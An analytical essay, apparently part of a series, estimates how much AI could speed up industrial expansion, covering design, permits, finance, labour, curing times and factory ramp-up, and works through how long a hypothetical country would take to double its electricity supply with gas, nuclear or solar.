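AI would help most with design. The Samsung engineer thinks engineering work could go 100 to 1,000 times faster. An exchange in the newsletter Understanding AI makes the same point about rockets, and adds that AI could speed up building and testing them much less. Mines are an exception, since their owners can't design a pit until they have drilled the ore body. A state that orders one standard design saves time on every later project, as happened with the rubber programme and China's reactors.

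AI could draft an environmental report in days, and more officials could process it sooner, but neither would settle a dispute over whether to build. Governments can decide quickly when they want to, as Germany did for its gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven. Courts or later governments may reverse a fast decision, so deciding quickly saves the most time where reversal is unlikely.

A rich owner or a state could avoid the years that projects such as the Celestial nickel mine spent looking for finance. Better analysis might reassure some lenders, but it would not remove the risk that prices fall.

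Until new factories open, money or authority only moves some customers ahead of others in an equipment queue. AI could help everyone a little by finding out why foundries scrap so many turbine blades. Extra workers help only if a factory has enough test bays and castings for them.

Construction depends heavily on labour where crews can work side by side, as on a solar farm, and less where tasks must be done in sequence, as in a reactor. Binder thinks robots could do most of the remaining manual work on industrial sites because it is coarse and heavy, although he has not checked this task by task. Fitting out a dense chemical plant would be harder for them. Better planning would keep crews from standing idle, and authorities can direct scarce workers to chosen sites.

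Some physical processes take a fixed time. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, precast concrete cures for two weeks, and a wafer for advanced chips takes about 90 days to process. New equipment may have to run for weeks or months before its faults appear. Most of these waits are much shorter than the years projects spend in queues, and builders can do other work during many of them. Officials can waive tests, but this risks failures like the cracked hulls of the Liberty ships.

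Ramping up a factory involves running trials and analysing the results. Suppose a chip factory needs six rounds of trial production, each with three months of processing and one month of analysis. Instant analysis would cut the total from 24 months to 18. If AI also learned enough from each round to need only three rounds, the total would fall to nine months. The Samsung engineer expects analysis to become much faster but doubts that simulation can replace trials. Binder assumes that AI would cut commissioning times in heavy industry to about a third, so his figure depends on fewer trials as well as quicker analysis.

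### One buyer, one state and a whole economy

A single firm or AI system with a large budget can outbid others for existing turbines, rent an empty factory and hire away trained crews, while its purchases remain small compared with the market. A state can also stop making one thing to make another. But when a whole economy expands, there is nobody left to outbid, and any industry that gives up a machine or a worker may be one that the others need.

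Converting existing plants helps a state more than a whole economy. American car factories could make aircraft engines because the country could do without new cars for a few years. In Binder's transition model, dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse brings the first doubling of utilities forward by a few months at most. People still need most of what those assets provide, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making steel.

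The table gives a rough idea of what each could finish, assuming skilled AI management from the first day.

| Builder | After one year | After three years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm buying in existing markets | A few hundred megawatts of data centre next to an existing building | A large factory, if its site and permits were ready | Almost any kind of plant, and a mine at a deposit that others had explored |
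| A state that can take over plants | Extra shifts and some converted factories | Many new plants, some at full output | Reactors, long power lines and several large mines |
| A whole economy | More output from existing plants, but few new ones | Many new factories, with electricity not yet doubled | One to three doublings of electricity, if Binder is right |

(The last row assumes that robots can replace workers from the start, and the delays of half a year to a year in Binder's table. With a two-year ramp-up, even the first doubling would take most of the decade.)

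A government's power to direct industry matters most in the early years, when the expansion depends on existing plants. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, with Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to build AGI but win the race to expand industry. A democracy can also commandeer factories, as the United States did in its war programme, though only after it was attacked.

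### Doubling a country's electricity supply

A hypothetical country of 65 million people uses 300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 34 gigawatts. It could double its supply by building about 38 large reactors, 40 gigawatts of gas plants or 230 gigawatts of solar farms.

Gas plants would be quick to build if turbines were available, but GE Vernova's queue is already about five years long. Making 40 gigawatts of turbines would take the company about 20 months at the rate it plans for 2028, so if the country paid to move to the front of the queue, the customers behind it would wait up to 20 months longer. Smaller turbines arrive in 18 to 36 months, but suppliers would have to expand to make 40 gigawatts of them.

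Companies worldwide started building only 11 reactors in 2025, so the country's 38 would equal about three and a half years of global starts. If it poured the first concrete for all 38 after two years of planning and built each in 62 months, as long as Zhangzhou 2 took, it would finish in just over seven years. At the median construction time of 6.3 years, it would take more than eight years, and a country with no nuclear industry would need longer to plan.

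Solar panels are easier to buy. China installed 275 gigawatts in 11 months of 2025, more than this country would need in total. The table gives the times, in months, for one solar farm and its connections.

| Stage | Typical | Best | Basis for the best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, land and approvals | 20 | 6 | Assumes a standard design on state land |
| Grid study and agreement | 30 | 12 | American median for very small plants |
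| Large transformer, from order | 33 | 12 | Quick deliveries from China |
| Construction and commissioning | 21 | 18 | Earlier Australian average |
| Review of a new power line | 46 | 12 | Quickest American impact statements |
| Construction of the line | 24 | 24 | SunZia |

Design and the grid study can overlap, so a farm typically takes 30 + 21 = 51 months, close to the American median of 55 for plants of all types. At best it takes 12 + 18 = 30 months. The transformer causes no delay if the owner orders it early enough. If the owner waits for the grid agreement before ordering it, and each step takes its typical time, the finished farm would stand idle for a year.

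One farm's lead time is a poor guide to how long 230 gigawatts would take to build. In both cases here, the country keeps building at its present rate until the first extra farms open. In the fast case, yearly additions then double every year, as American aircraft factory space nearly did during the war. In the slower case, they double every two years, roughly the pace that Davidson and Hadshar cite for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars.

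| Solar added each year at the start | Best lead time, then doubling every year | Typical lead time, then doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 gigawatts | 6.9 years | 11.7 years |
| 20 gigawatts | 4.9 years | 7.5 years |

The starting rate matters about as much as the lead time, because a country with a large solar industry has more crews and suppliers to expand from. New power lines would take 36 months at best and typically 70. If work on them began on the first day, they would be ready before most of the solar farms in every case except the slow one that starts at 20 gigawatts. These figures leave out the batteries or back-up plants the country would also need for the night.

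The assumption about labour is the weakest part of the fast case. By the end, the country would be adding 160 gigawatts of solar a year, more than 11 times as much per person as China does now. If it only matched China's rate per person, it would add 14 gigawatts a year, and the expansion would take more than 16 years. Capable construction robots would therefore save far more time than faster permits. Without such robots, the country would have to hire foreign crews, which would be harder if its neighbours were expanding too.

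### What the forecasts depend on

The forecasts for the first few years depend heavily on whether existing plants can produce more. In Binder's model without construction delays, running everything around the clock cuts the time utilities take to first double from 4.3 years to 2.4. Factories that run a single shift, as aircraft makers did in 1938, can increase output the most. Machine shops that sit idle at night could therefore help early, when machinery is scarce. Advanced chip factories have less spare capacity, and solar farms can't generate power at night.

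Scarce parts will matter less if engineers can design machines that need fewer of them. Robots with simple grippers need fewer reducers, and Denain and Rivière note that better software has already let such grippers do precise work. ASML's machines have no comparable substitute yet. The Samsung engineer would reconsider if ASML raised its output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, or if AI found another way to print advanced chips.

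*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (Binder, 2026) calculates that a solar power system redesigned to last only one year, with storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, could eventually produce the energy used to make it in about ten days, compared with roughly a year for today's panels. The redesign saves energy because most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it last for decades. Building enough of these systems for 100 terawatts would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium, although other designs may avoid caesium. The system also relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and the calculation assumes decades of engineering progress.

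The writer Ajeya Cotra expects AI to invent such things much faster, with molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft arriving a year or two after a large population of superhuman AI systems exists. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) replies that almost nobody has worked out how long particular technologies would take, even with abundant AI. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that a new part needs testing and a production line as well as a design. If testing and setting up the line take three years in total, even a brilliant design finished on the first day would add little to output before the fourth year.

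Permission is harder to forecast than either. Binder's argument that some country would always allow an automated economy is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide refusal would last. It is weaker evidence that any particular project will go ahead, because a copper deposit can't move to a more willing country the way a robot factory can, and a power line has to cross the land between its two ends.
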